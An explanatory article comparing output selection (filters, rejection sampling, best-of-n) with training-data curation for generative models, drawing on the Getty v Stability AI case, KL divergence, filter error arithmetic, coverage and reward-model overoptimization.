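# Selecting a generative model's outputs versus curating its training data

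## What does it mean to select a model's outputs or to curate its training data?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many existing texts or images to produce new ones. Its developer can control what reaches the user by selecting the model's outputs or by curating its training data. In output selection, the developer has the trained model generate samples and delivers only those that pass a test or score best. In training-data curation, the developer removes, adds, reweights or labels examples before the model learns from them. Many developers use both methods.

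Selection and curation are both easier to understand if we think of the model as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described the image generator Stable Diffusion in these terms in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a dispute between a picture agency and the company behind the generator. The model forms a distribution from its training data, and running the model means sampling from that distribution. Each sample is a single output, such as a picture or a paragraph. The prompt, the text a user types in, changes the distribution, so that "a red bicycle" makes bicycles likely and whales very unlikely. Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, write $p_\theta(x \mid \text{prompt})$ for the probability of an image $x$ given a prompt, where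 $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. These are numbers that start out random and that training updates as the network processes more examples. Running the model afterwards requires the weights and a prompt, but not the training data.

Because the draw is random, one prompt gives many different results. Stable Diffusion starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step until the picture fits the prompt. A user who reuses the same seed, the number that sets the starting noise, gets practically the same picture every time. A language model also draws at random. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats.

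### One logo, from the web to the screen

Suppose a developer wants its illustration model never to draw a certain shoe company's logo, a striped heron. The model draws the heron on runners' shoes even when customers don't ask for it, because many runners in the training pictures wore shoes with that logo.

Real models do this. Malarz and colleagues built a set of 1,759 prompts aimed at twelve brands. For each brand, about 50 prompts name it and up to 100 only hint at it, for example by saying "German car" instead of "BMW". A model that answers questions about images then judged whether each picture conveyed the brand. The average brand presence score was 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.75 for the newer version 3.5. The team kept only prompts that elicited the brands, so these scores don't show how often brands appear in ordinary use. The rise between versions is still informative, because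 older models tended to garble the logos that newer ones draw cleanly.

The Getty case concerned the same kind of mark, the grey band with the company's name that covers preview pictures on its websites. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a distorted version of the band on pictures it generated, and we can use the evidence in the case to follow such a mark through every stage.

Curation starts at the first stage, data collection. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images with their captions, then filtered it into subsets. Stability AI, the defendant, used some of these subsets for its models. In the heron example, the developer would run the pictures through a data filter, a classifier or rule that determines which training examples to keep, and drop those in which the filter detects a heron.

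Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest training run, and it uses broad data. The technical experts on both sides of the Getty case agreed that the chance of a watermark appearing depends at least on the prompt and on how often the watermark occurs in the training data. They also thought the training data had probably needed to include the watermark on many different pictures, because a model trained on many copies of a single watermarked picture would have memorised the whole picture. A heron on ten thousand different shoes is therefore the kind of pattern a model learns by itself.

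Fine-tuning comes next, in smaller training runs that adapt the model, for instance to a publisher's house style. The developer chooses the data for these runs too, and so can curate again. A careless choice can also reintroduce the heron if the house-style pictures contain it.

Then a customer types "runner on a beach at sunrise" and the model generates a sample. Output selection happens only at this point, before the customer sees anything. The selector, which judges the finished sample, can be a classifier, a fixed rule, a person, or a reward model trained to score outputs by how much people would like them. Selection doesn't change the model's weights.

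### Forms of selection

The simplest selector is a pass-or-fail filter, which checks one sample and either delivers it or withholds it. If the sample is withheld, the customer gets a blank or an apology. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, classify such output filters as changes to the system around the model, since the model itself is unchanged.

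In rejection sampling, the program keeps drawing samples until one passes. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the name comes from computational statistics, where people often can't sample from the distribution they want, so they sample from an easier one and check each draw. Lambert and many others who work on language models use the term more broadly, for a procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring samples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this procedure goes beyond selection.

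The number of samples rejection sampling needs depends on the acceptance rate, the share of samples that pass. If 95 of every 100 pictures of a beach runner come out without a heron, the program generates an average of 1.05 pictures for each one it delivers. For a prompt on which only 2 in 100 pass, it generates an average of 50. If the model never produces what the customer wants, rejection sampling can't deliver it. The probability the model gives to the wanted outputs is called coverage.

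In best-of-n, the program draws a fixed number of samples, n, and delivers the one the selector scores highest, with no pass mark. Lambert stresses that this sampling technique does not modify the model, and notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related methods to put extra computing into an answer. Without a pass mark, the customer still gets a picture with the heron in it if all n samples show the bird.

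A person can also do the selecting. DreamStudio, Stability's own website for running the model, presents four pictures per request unless the user changes the number. If each picture has an independent 5% chance of containing a heron, about 19% of these batches contain at least one heron, but only one batch in 160,000 has a heron in all four pictures. A customer will therefore nearly always find a picture without a heron to keep, but will already have seen any herons in the batch, which may be what the developer wanted to prevent. The developer can avoid this by paying an employee to select pictures before delivery.

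Each of these methods needs a selector that can recognise the logo. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks Spiderman has probably been trained on pictures of him, so a company may remove the character from its model and still have to keep him somewhere in its system. A brand can also be recognisable without its logo. Malarz and colleagues count the outline of the Coca-Cola bottle and the grille of a BMW as brand features, and a detector that recognises only the printed logo will miss both. Whoever writes the data filter must also decide which features count as part of the brand.

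For some tasks, there may be no way to intervene before the model produces its outputs. *DOGS* (2026), a paper on generating logos from short descriptions, observes that systems using free-text prompts don't penalise closeness to an existing logo during generation, so it leaves infringements in those systems to be caught by a filter afterwards.

### Forms of curation

Removing data is the most familiar form of curation. *ToReMi* (2025), a paper on choosing data for language models, lists the usual steps before pretraining as filtering by language, quality and content, followed by deduplication. Some filters are hand-written rules and others are trained classifiers. A pipeline in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removes exact and near duplicates, scores texts by perplexity (how improbable they are under a small language model), and keeps those that pass a quality classifier. Labeling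 for the classifier began with 5,000 Chinese samples that people marked by hand.

Classifiers give probabilities, so someone has to set a threshold for removing an example. For version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion, the data filter dropped every picture it rated more than 50% likely to carry a watermark. Professor Brox, one of the experts, could not tell how many watermarked pictures remained, and he accepted that the filter had plainly not stopped the model from drawing watermarks. Both experts agreed that even the best filter of this kind misses some watermarked pictures. A developer can also remove only part of an example. If a picture shows a heron and a runner, the developer can paint out the heron and still use the picture to teach the model about runners.

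Curation can also mean adding data. The developer of the illustration model could buy thousands of pictures of plain shoes, so that most shoes in the training data have no logo. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models for business use, describes a cheaper, related method called targeted up-sampling, in which training draws more often on chosen kinds of document already in the collection.

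Up-sampling is one case of reweighting, which changes how much each example counts. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares 23 recipes for pretraining data, six of which differ only in their proportions of better-scoring and worse-scoring data from one web collection. Deduplication can also act as reweighting when it keeps some of the duplicates. The xGen-small team keeps several near-duplicates from each cluster, because earlier studies had found that too strict a clean-up can lower quality. For a logo, the number of copies also matters because duplication can lead to memorisation. The experts in the Getty case thought duplication was the most likely main cause of memorisation, and cited a study that had found it in images with between 200 and 3,000 copies.

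Labelling keeps the example and changes the information attached to it. Sometimes the labels are used only to sort the data. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, a small labelling model tags texts by category so that the team can select among them later. Labels can also be used in training. If the caption of every picture with the heron logo mentioned the logo, the model might learn to associate the logo with those words and leave it out when a prompt doesn't contain them. The Getty evidence gives this some indirect support. The experts found it hard to predict which prompts would produce the watermark because it had appeared with so many different captions in the training data.

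The timing of curation also matters. Version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion resumed training from earlier weights, and there is no evidence that anyone had filtered watermarked images out of the data used to train those weights. For version 2.0, Stability trained from random weights on a new dataset. A developer who discovers the heron late can likewise either continue training on cleaner data or start over.

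### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques change what a model delivers but are neither selection nor curation. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's text, describes three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting people's preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model by sampling from it and rating the samples. If the reward model gave herons low scores, the model would gradually stop producing them. Like selection, RLHF uses a scorer, but it changes the model's weights. It differs from curation because the training signal comes from scores on the model's own samples rather than from a choice among collected examples.

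Activation steering works without changing the model's weights. While the model runs, it adds a pattern associated with some concept to the network's internal signals, or hidden states, or subtracts the pattern from them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attempts to make language models forget things, distinguishes suppression at the input, in the hidden states, and in the raw scores from which the model draws its next token. All three kinds of suppression act before there is a finished sample to judge.

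Controlling the prompt is separate from both selecting outputs and curating training data. Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures. Users tried negative prompts, which list things to leave out. One user reported on a forum that excluding "watermark" or "text" usually worked, but another still got a faint watermark.

### What "control" can mean

A developer who claims to have the heron under control could mean that customers rarely see it. This is a claim about frequency, the share of delivered pictures that show a heron across the prompts customers actually send. Selection directly reduces this share. If the model puts a heron in 5% of beach pictures, and a selector rejects 90% of the pictures with herons and none of the others, about 0.5% of delivered beach pictures show a heron, although the model still draws herons as often as before.

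The choice of prompts can badly distort such a figure. Some of the prompts that Getty's lawyers used to test Stable Diffusion were captions copied from Getty's websites, and the experts agreed that this probably overstated how often the model produces watermarks in general. Neither expert thought that the tests measured a probability.

The tests could establish whether a model was able to produce the unwanted mark, meaning that at least one prompt gives the mark more than a negligible probability. Professor Brox described them as "a proof of existence". A single watermarked picture proves this ability, which no number of failed attempts can rule out. About 2,600 attempts on two later versions, SD XL and 1.6, used prompts designed to bring up a watermark and produced none. Separate experiments, which Getty had run for another part of its case, then turned up one watermarked picture from SD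 XL and three from version 1.6. The law firm CMS explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, despite this ability, the judge found no trade mark infringement through likely confusion for these two versions, because there was no evidence that real users in the UK had generated such pictures.

Curation aims to change what a model is able to produce, but it does not guarantee the result. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The collection contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like him. In the same way, street photographs could bring the heron into a curated collection.

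Control can also mean an effect that lasts when someone else runs the model. In August 2022 Stability made version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion available on DreamStudio, which runs on the company's machines, and the weights were also free to download (open weights). A company can put a selector between every sample and the customer on its own servers, but that selector can't filter the outputs of someone who downloads the weights and runs the model offline. The effects of curation remain in the downloaded weights, though an expert user can train the model further on their own data, which may contain many pictures of herons even if the curators removed them. Stability did not publish the weights of version 1.6, so anyone who wanted a picture from it had to use the company's servers.

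## When do filtering the data and filtering the outputs give the same result?

Filtering the training data and filtering the outputs give exactly the same result when the model perfectly reproduces the probabilities in its training data and the filter makes the same judgements at both stages. Real models and filters don't fully meet either condition.

### The ideal case

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a continuation, the text or picture that follows it. In the unfiltered training data, $y$ follows $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if $y$ is an acceptable continuation of $x$ and 0 if it isn't. The acceptance rate for the prompt is the total probability of its acceptable continuations:

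$$Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last is unacceptable. The acceptance rate is then 0.9. If the training data contain 1,000 examples of this prompt, a perfect data filter deletes the 100 with the third continuation and leaves 700 with the first and 200 with the second. A model that fits the remaining 900 perfectly gives the first continuation a probability of 700/900, or 0.78, and the second 0.22. For any prompt with at least one acceptable continuation, the curated model's distribution is

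$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

Now suppose the developer trains on all 1,000 examples and uses rejection sampling instead. The first draw delivers the first continuation with probability 0.7. With probability 0.1 the selector rejects the draw, and the program tries again with the same probabilities. The first continuation's total chance of delivery is therefore 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.7 and so on, which adds up to 0.7/0.9, or 0.78 again. The same sum works for every acceptable continuation:

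$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \bigl(1-Z(x)\bigr)^k\, p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) calls this distribution the gold model because it excludes unacceptable outputs and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. Suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to generate "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" as "Potatoes were first cultivated in Africa". If both sentences pass the filter, the first is still 100 times as likely afterwards.

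KL divergence measures how far filtering moves the distribution from the original. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, taken over outputs from the filtered distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Filtering multiplies the probability of every surviving output by $1/Z$, so the divergence is $-\ln Z$, the smallest possible for any distribution that excludes all the unacceptable outputs. In the three-continuation example it is 0.105 nats. Kim and colleagues tested a much stricter filter. They had the language model Gemma-2B write texts of 30 tokens and accepted only those containing "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, which corresponds to 6.1 nats.

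The same formula applies to continuous outputs such as images. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no $A$ with a non-negative score, so doubling a picture's score doubles its probability relative to the others. *FAST* (2023), a paper on image generators, calls output filtering "weak unlearning" because the filter is meant to imitate the outputs of a model retrained without the unwanted data.

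### Filtering as conditioning

The formula conditions a distribution over outputs on the output being acceptable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this view to language models, with the original model as the prior, the requirement as the evidence, and the conditioned distribution as the posterior. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to approximate the posterior, whereas rejection sampling draws from it directly.

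Their main subject is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which training maximizes a reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model. The optimal model gives each output a probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If the reward is 1 for acceptable continuations and 0 for others, the unacceptable continuation in our example keeps a probability of 3.9% when $\beta$ is 1, but only about 5 in a million when $\beta$ is 0.1. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the optimum approaches the filtered distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the mathematics but warns that such limiting results only suggest what happens in real training.

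Fine-tuning on curated data leads to the same target. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective, which here is the chance $J$ that the model's output passes. A derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \ln u$. If $u$ is the ratio between an output's new probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ and its old one, the inequality gives

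$$J \ge \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)\left[1 + \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Only the term $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ depends on the new model, and it counts only for acceptable outputs. Raising the bound therefore means making the kept examples more probable, which is what ordinary training on them does. The bound is highest at the filtered distribution, where it equals $Z(1 - \ln Z)$. When the acceptance rate $Z$ is 0.9, this is 0.995, close to the true pass rate of 1, but when $Z$ is 0.1, it is only 0.33. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes more generally that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that supplied the data.

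A model can pass the filter every time without matching the filtered distribution. If it always produced the first of our three continuations, it would never produce the second, which is also acceptable. Training on the filtered examples keeps both, with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that once the developer removes the negative examples, the standard training loss compares the model with an explicit target, the data distribution reweighted by reward.

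### When no continuation is acceptable

If $Z(x)$ is 0, the formula divides zero by zero and the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose a customer asks the illustration model for a close-up of the heron logo, and the developer accepts only pictures that match the prompt and contain no heron logo. No picture can meet both conditions, so a perfect selector rejects every sample until the program reaches the developer's limit, and the customer gets no picture. Kim and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one acceptable output exists. Kruszewski and colleagues train only on solvable problems and never let their estimate of the acceptance rate fall below 0.0001.

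The data filter deletes every example of the prompt, but the curated model still draws something when a customer types it, because a generative model has an output distribution for every prompt, including those without training data. What it draws depends on how it extrapolates from other prompts. It may draw a plain shoe, a live heron in a lake, or a bird that closely resembles the logo.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) shows one way such extrapolation can work. It fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small and now old language model, on multiple-choice questions. The two training sets differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions, which were spread evenly over A to D in one set and split equally between B and C in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, each copy's predictions moved towards the answers it had learned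 for unfamiliar questions. This suggests that a developer should replace the deleted examples, for instance with refusals. A refusal gives the prompt an acceptable continuation, so $Z(x)$ is no longer 0.

Extrapolation can also produce bad responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes responses to short mixed-script strings with no clear request. The models identified the prompt as unreadable and frequently named the right response, such as asking for clarification, but then kept generating text. Some invented a task, and others repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. These examples were chosen to illustrate the patterns, so they don't show how common such failures are.

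The methods differ in practice when the acceptance rate is very low. At a rate of 0.001, rejection sampling needs an average of 1,000 draws for each accepted output. Filtering the data keeps one example in 1,000, so a prompt with 5,000 examples is left with five. A perfect model would still match the distribution of selected outputs, but a real model has to learn it from those five examples.

### What filter errors do

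Suppose 5% of items are bad, and a filter misses 10% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are bad and 950 are good. The filter lets through 5 bad items and 931 good ones, so about 0.53% of what remains is bad.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a shortcut for this calculation. A filter multiplies the odds that an item is good by the share of good items it accepts, divided by the share of bad items it accepts. Here the multiplier is 0.98/0.10, or 9.8. The odds start at 19 to 1 and rise to about 186 to 1. A second filter with the same error rates and independent errors multiplies them by 9.8 again, to about 1,825 to 1, so about 0.055% of the items that pass both filters are bad.

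| Filtering of 1,000 items | Bad items left | Good items left | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One filter | 5 | 931 | 0.53% |
| Second filter, independent errors | 0.5 | 912.4 | 0.055% |
| Second filter misses half of what the first missed | 2.5 | 912.4 | 0.27% |
| Second filter misses everything the first missed | 5 | 912.4 | 0.55% |

Shared errors weaken the second filter because the only bad items that reach it are those the first filter missed. If both filters recognise only the printed heron, both will miss a heron stitched into the fabric of a shoe. In the last row of the table, the second filter removes no bad items and discards about 19 good ones, so the share of bad items rises slightly. Running the same classifier a second time changes nothing, because it accepts the same items again.

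The independence assumption is easy to make without noticing. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), for instance, combines several imperfect checkers of a model's answers by multiplying their probabilities. The product is correct only if, among wrong answers and among right answers separately, one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. To learn what a second filter adds, a developer should therefore measure its miss rate on the bad items the first one missed.

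Curation and selection can still be equivalent when the filter makes errors. In the formula, we can replace $A(x,y)$ with the probability that the filter accepts $y$. With the error rates above, the unacceptable continuation in our first example ends up at about 1.1% with either method. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the data that survive an imperfect classifier as a mixture of wanted and unwanted examples. A model that fits this mixture perfectly will reproduce the unwanted part too.

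The developer can also filter at both stages. If the model perfectly fits data that are 0.53% bad, an output filter with the same error rates as the data filter reduces the bad share of delivered outputs to 0.055%, provided the two filters' errors are independent. Using one classifier for both jobs loses this benefit, because the bad examples the model learned from are the ones that classifier can't detect.

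The initial share of good samples matters as much as the filter's error rates. If only 1% of samples for a prompt are good, the same filter raises the odds of a good output from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 10, so 91% of delivered outputs are still bad. If no samples are good, anything delivered is a bad sample that the filter missed. The filter passes 10% of bad samples, so the chance of delivering one within four attempts is about 34% if the misses are independent. With unlimited attempts, the program will eventually deliver one. Capping the number of attempts therefore limits this risk as well as saving computation.

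### Models that don't match the ideal

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. Filter errors are a failure of the first kind and can affect both methods. Imperfect fit, the second kind, mostly hurts curation, because selection still filters an imperfect model's outputs.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the statistical objective of pretraining leads to errors even when the training data contain none. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Removing every false birthday from the data wouldn't change this, but a selector with a reliable list of birthdays could reject the model's false ones.

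Curation also can't reduce the probability of an unwanted text to exactly zero, because a language model computes its token probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every token a nonzero probability. Kim and colleagues add that fine-tuning is an inefficient way to teach a model to avoid something. If the developer deletes every text containing a forbidden word, the model has to learn to avoid the word from its absence alone.

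Their experiment with the word "amazing" shows how large the gap can be. Fine-tuning Gemma-2B on texts that had passed the filter brought the model closer to the target distribution, but then the improvement stopped. A method that kept drawing fresh samples from the model as it improved did better, raising the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, though a perfect fit would have raised it to 1. The researchers still had to reject outputs without the word to guarantee that it appeared.

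Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar gap with mathematical proofs, which the program Lean can check automatically. Their target distribution contains only correct proofs. On 200 problems held out from training, the original model's single attempts were correct 55.3% of the time. Training with the same KL objective as fine-tuning on filtered samples raised this to 61.8%, and their most accurate variant reached 72.2%. Selecting outputs with Lean never delivers an incorrect proof. The original model produced a correct proof within 256 attempts for 86.5% of the problems, and the selector would have delivered nothing for the rest. Because the test problems were new to the models, the results reflect both imperfect fit and imperfect generalisation.

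In some cases no practical language model can match the filtered distribution, however much data it has. Kim and colleagues imagine a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that accepts only correct solutions. Checking a solution is easy, but the model writes the puzzle first, so to match the filtered distribution it must never write a puzzle that has no solution. Deciding whether a solution exists takes too long in general if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. The proof rules out a general method, but a simple rule about logos may not cause the same difficulty.

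Selection can also miss the target distribution if the program intervenes before a sample is complete. Suppose a model starts half its sentences with mosquitoes and half with rain, and the forbidden word "malaria" follows in 90% of the mosquito sentences and 10% of the rain sentences. If the program rejects every sentence containing the word, 10% of the remaining sentences are about mosquitoes and 90% are about rain. If it instead blocks "malaria" as the model is about to write it, half the sentences are still about mosquitoes. Lipkin and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, warn of this distortion in token-by-token methods, which can also leave the model with no valid way to continue. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exact distribution with less computation by avoiding samples it has already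 rejected.

Generalisation causes a different problem for curation. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) points out that a deployed model almost never meets the exact prompts from its training data. It answers a new prompt by drawing on many related examples. Deleting some of them can therefore change its answers to prompts the filter wasn't meant to affect, whereas an output selector affects only the samples it checks. For example, removing herons from shoe pictures might also make the model worse at drawing birds. An ability may also survive the removal of its most obvious examples.

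### Filters that judge different things

The derivation assumes that $A(x,y)$ means the same thing during curation and selection. In practice, a data filter often evaluates whole documents, while a selector evaluates a single answer to a known prompt. Suppose each document has 20 passages, and each passage independently has a 5% chance of being bad. A filter that removes any document with a bad passage keeps only 36% of the documents. It removes all the bad passages, but it also discards good passages that make up about 59% of the total. A selector evaluating one passage at a time would reject only the bad 5%.

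Context also makes the results differ. A history book may quote a racist letter to explain it, and a data filter may reasonably keep the book. The same letter would be unacceptable as a chatbot's reply to a request for a joke. Web pages also aren't divided into prompts and answers. During training, the text up to each point in a page serves as a prompt for what follows, so one decision about the page affects thousands of continuations. Curation and selection would again give the same result if the model generated whole pages and the selector judged them by the data filter's rule, but few users ask for whole pages.

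A classifier's error rate can also change when the material changes. Suppose the developer trains a filter on pages written by people, measures a miss rate of 10%, and then uses it to select the model's answers. The filter may accept a false or insulting answer because its calm, tidy style resembles good writing. Similarly, a detector trained only on real watermarks might miss the distorted versions of Getty's watermark that Stable Diffusion drew. If the miss rate rises to 30% and the other figures stay the same, 1.6% of the delivered items are bad instead of 0.53%. To measure the miss rate on the model's outputs, the developer needs people to label samples of them, including samples the filter has accepted.

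## How far can selection change what a model delivers?

When a selector applies a fixed test, the acceptance rate determines how far the delivered outputs move from the model's own distribution. With best-of-n, which has no pass mark, the developer sets the strength of selection by choosing how many samples to draw. Drawing more samples helps little if the model almost never produces the wanted output, and it can make the results worse if the selector is imperfect.

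### Best-of-n

For each prompt, best-of-n draws n samples independently, scores them all and delivers the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the distribution this produces when no two outputs have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The program delivers $y$ if all n draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so

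$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

In one example, a model has three possible outputs with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from worst to best. Keeping the best of four draws lowers the probability of the worst output to 0.8% and raises the middle one to 64.8% and the best to 34.4%. The best output's probability rises less than fourfold. In general, best-of-n can't multiply any output's probability by more than n.

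Researchers long calculated the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The derivation ranks all possible outputs by score and gives each a percentile $u$ from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$ for the best draw.

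This formula assumes that every draw gives a different output. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, because draws can repeat. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples the program draws, it can at most deliver the better output every time, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is nearly exact for long texts and pictures, where any particular output is very improbable. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", it is well above the true value by about 20 draws.

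The win rate is the chance that the delivered sample beats one fresh draw from the model, with a tie counting as half a win. If we draw n + 1 samples and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, so without ties the program's choice from the other n wins with probability n/(n+1). Ties lower the win rate, so n/(n+1) is also an upper bound. In the example with two outputs, the win rate never exceeds 0.75.

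| Draws (n) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most | Chance of drawing a 1-in-10,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 9.5% |

Most of the improvement in win rate comes from the first few draws. The selector is also the judge here, so a win rate of 0.94 means the delivered sample usually scores higher. Whether customers would prefer it depends on how well the score reflects what they want.

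In rejection sampling with a pass mark on the score, if a share $w$ of samples reaches the mark, the win rate is $1 - w/2$ and the divergence is $-\ln w$. Matching the 0.94 win rate of best-of-16 requires a mark that about 11.8% of samples reach. This takes an average of 8.5 draws instead of 16, but it moves the distribution by 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. A small divergence suggests that the model's other abilities remain largely intact. Beirami and colleagues therefore favour best-of-n for staying close to the original model, because it achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for its divergence. They favour a pass mark for raising scores with limited computing.

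### Outputs the model rarely draws

Even a perfect selector can deliver a wanted output only if the model produces it. If that output has probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples include it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose a customer wants a runner seen from directly overhead, and the model produces this view once in 10,000 pictures. The chance that 16 pictures include it is about 0.16%. A 50% chance requires about 6,900 pictures, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000.

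Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this limit into a measure they call the coverage profile. Let $\pi$ be a distribution the developer would like to match and $\hat\pi$ the model. For a budget of N draws, the profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A model's coverage profile at a budget of N draws is the share of the target's outputs that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. Suppose a good illustrator would draw runners from the side 90% of the time and from overhead 10% of the time, while the model draws the overhead view only 0.01% of the time. The model produces this view 1,000 times too rarely, so its coverage profile is 0.1 for any budget up to 1,000 draws and 0 beyond that.

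The paper proves that, if the selector can tell success from failure, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. When the number of draws is proportional to N, best-of-n's success rate is lower than the target's by roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can miss poor coverage because it reflects the average mismatch between the model and its data, whereas coverage concerns the outputs where the mismatch is worst. Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph reasoning task and measured both during training. The KL divergence from the data kept improving, but coverage sometimes got worse. When many samples were drawn, coverage was also a better predictor than KL divergence of how often at least one would be correct. The version of a model with the lowest loss may therefore be a poor choice for a developer who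 plans to select outputs.

KL divergence can also overstate the mismatch. Suppose an output makes up 1% of the true distribution but doesn't appear in a small training set. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite, even though selection loses access to only 1% of the target. Similarly, the divergence measured over whole texts can grow in proportion to their length, but in the graph task, coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length.

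Coverage is hard to measure directly because nobody knows the exact probabilities of the distribution that produced the training data, unless the data come from another model whose probabilities are available. The theory also assumes that the data contain good answers to the task. If they don't, there is little reason to expect pretraining to provide the coverage that selection needs.

### When more draws make the result worse

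Most selectors use a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. If the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, selection partly favours outputs whose noise happens to be high. When quality and noise are both normally distributed and vary equally, the gain in true quality is half the gain in score. True quality still rises with more draws, but more slowly than the score.

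Quality falls with more draws only if the selector makes large mistakes on some of its highest-scoring samples. Suppose one picture in 1,000 has a strange texture that gets the top score, but customers find it worthless. The selector ranks all the other pictures correctly, and we measure their quality by percentile. The average quality of the picture delivered from $n$ draws is then $0.999^n \times n/(n+1)$. It is 0.50 for a single draw, 0.93 for 16 draws and 0.94 at the peak of 31 draws. At 1,000 draws it is 0.37, below that of a random picture, because 63% of batches contain a worthless picture, which the selector always picks.

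Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. The team used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then selected against these proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score after best-of-n followed

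$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak comes at 2 nats, or about 19 draws, the gain is gone by 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws. Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The team calculated KL divergence with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, but the difference should be small for long, varied answers.

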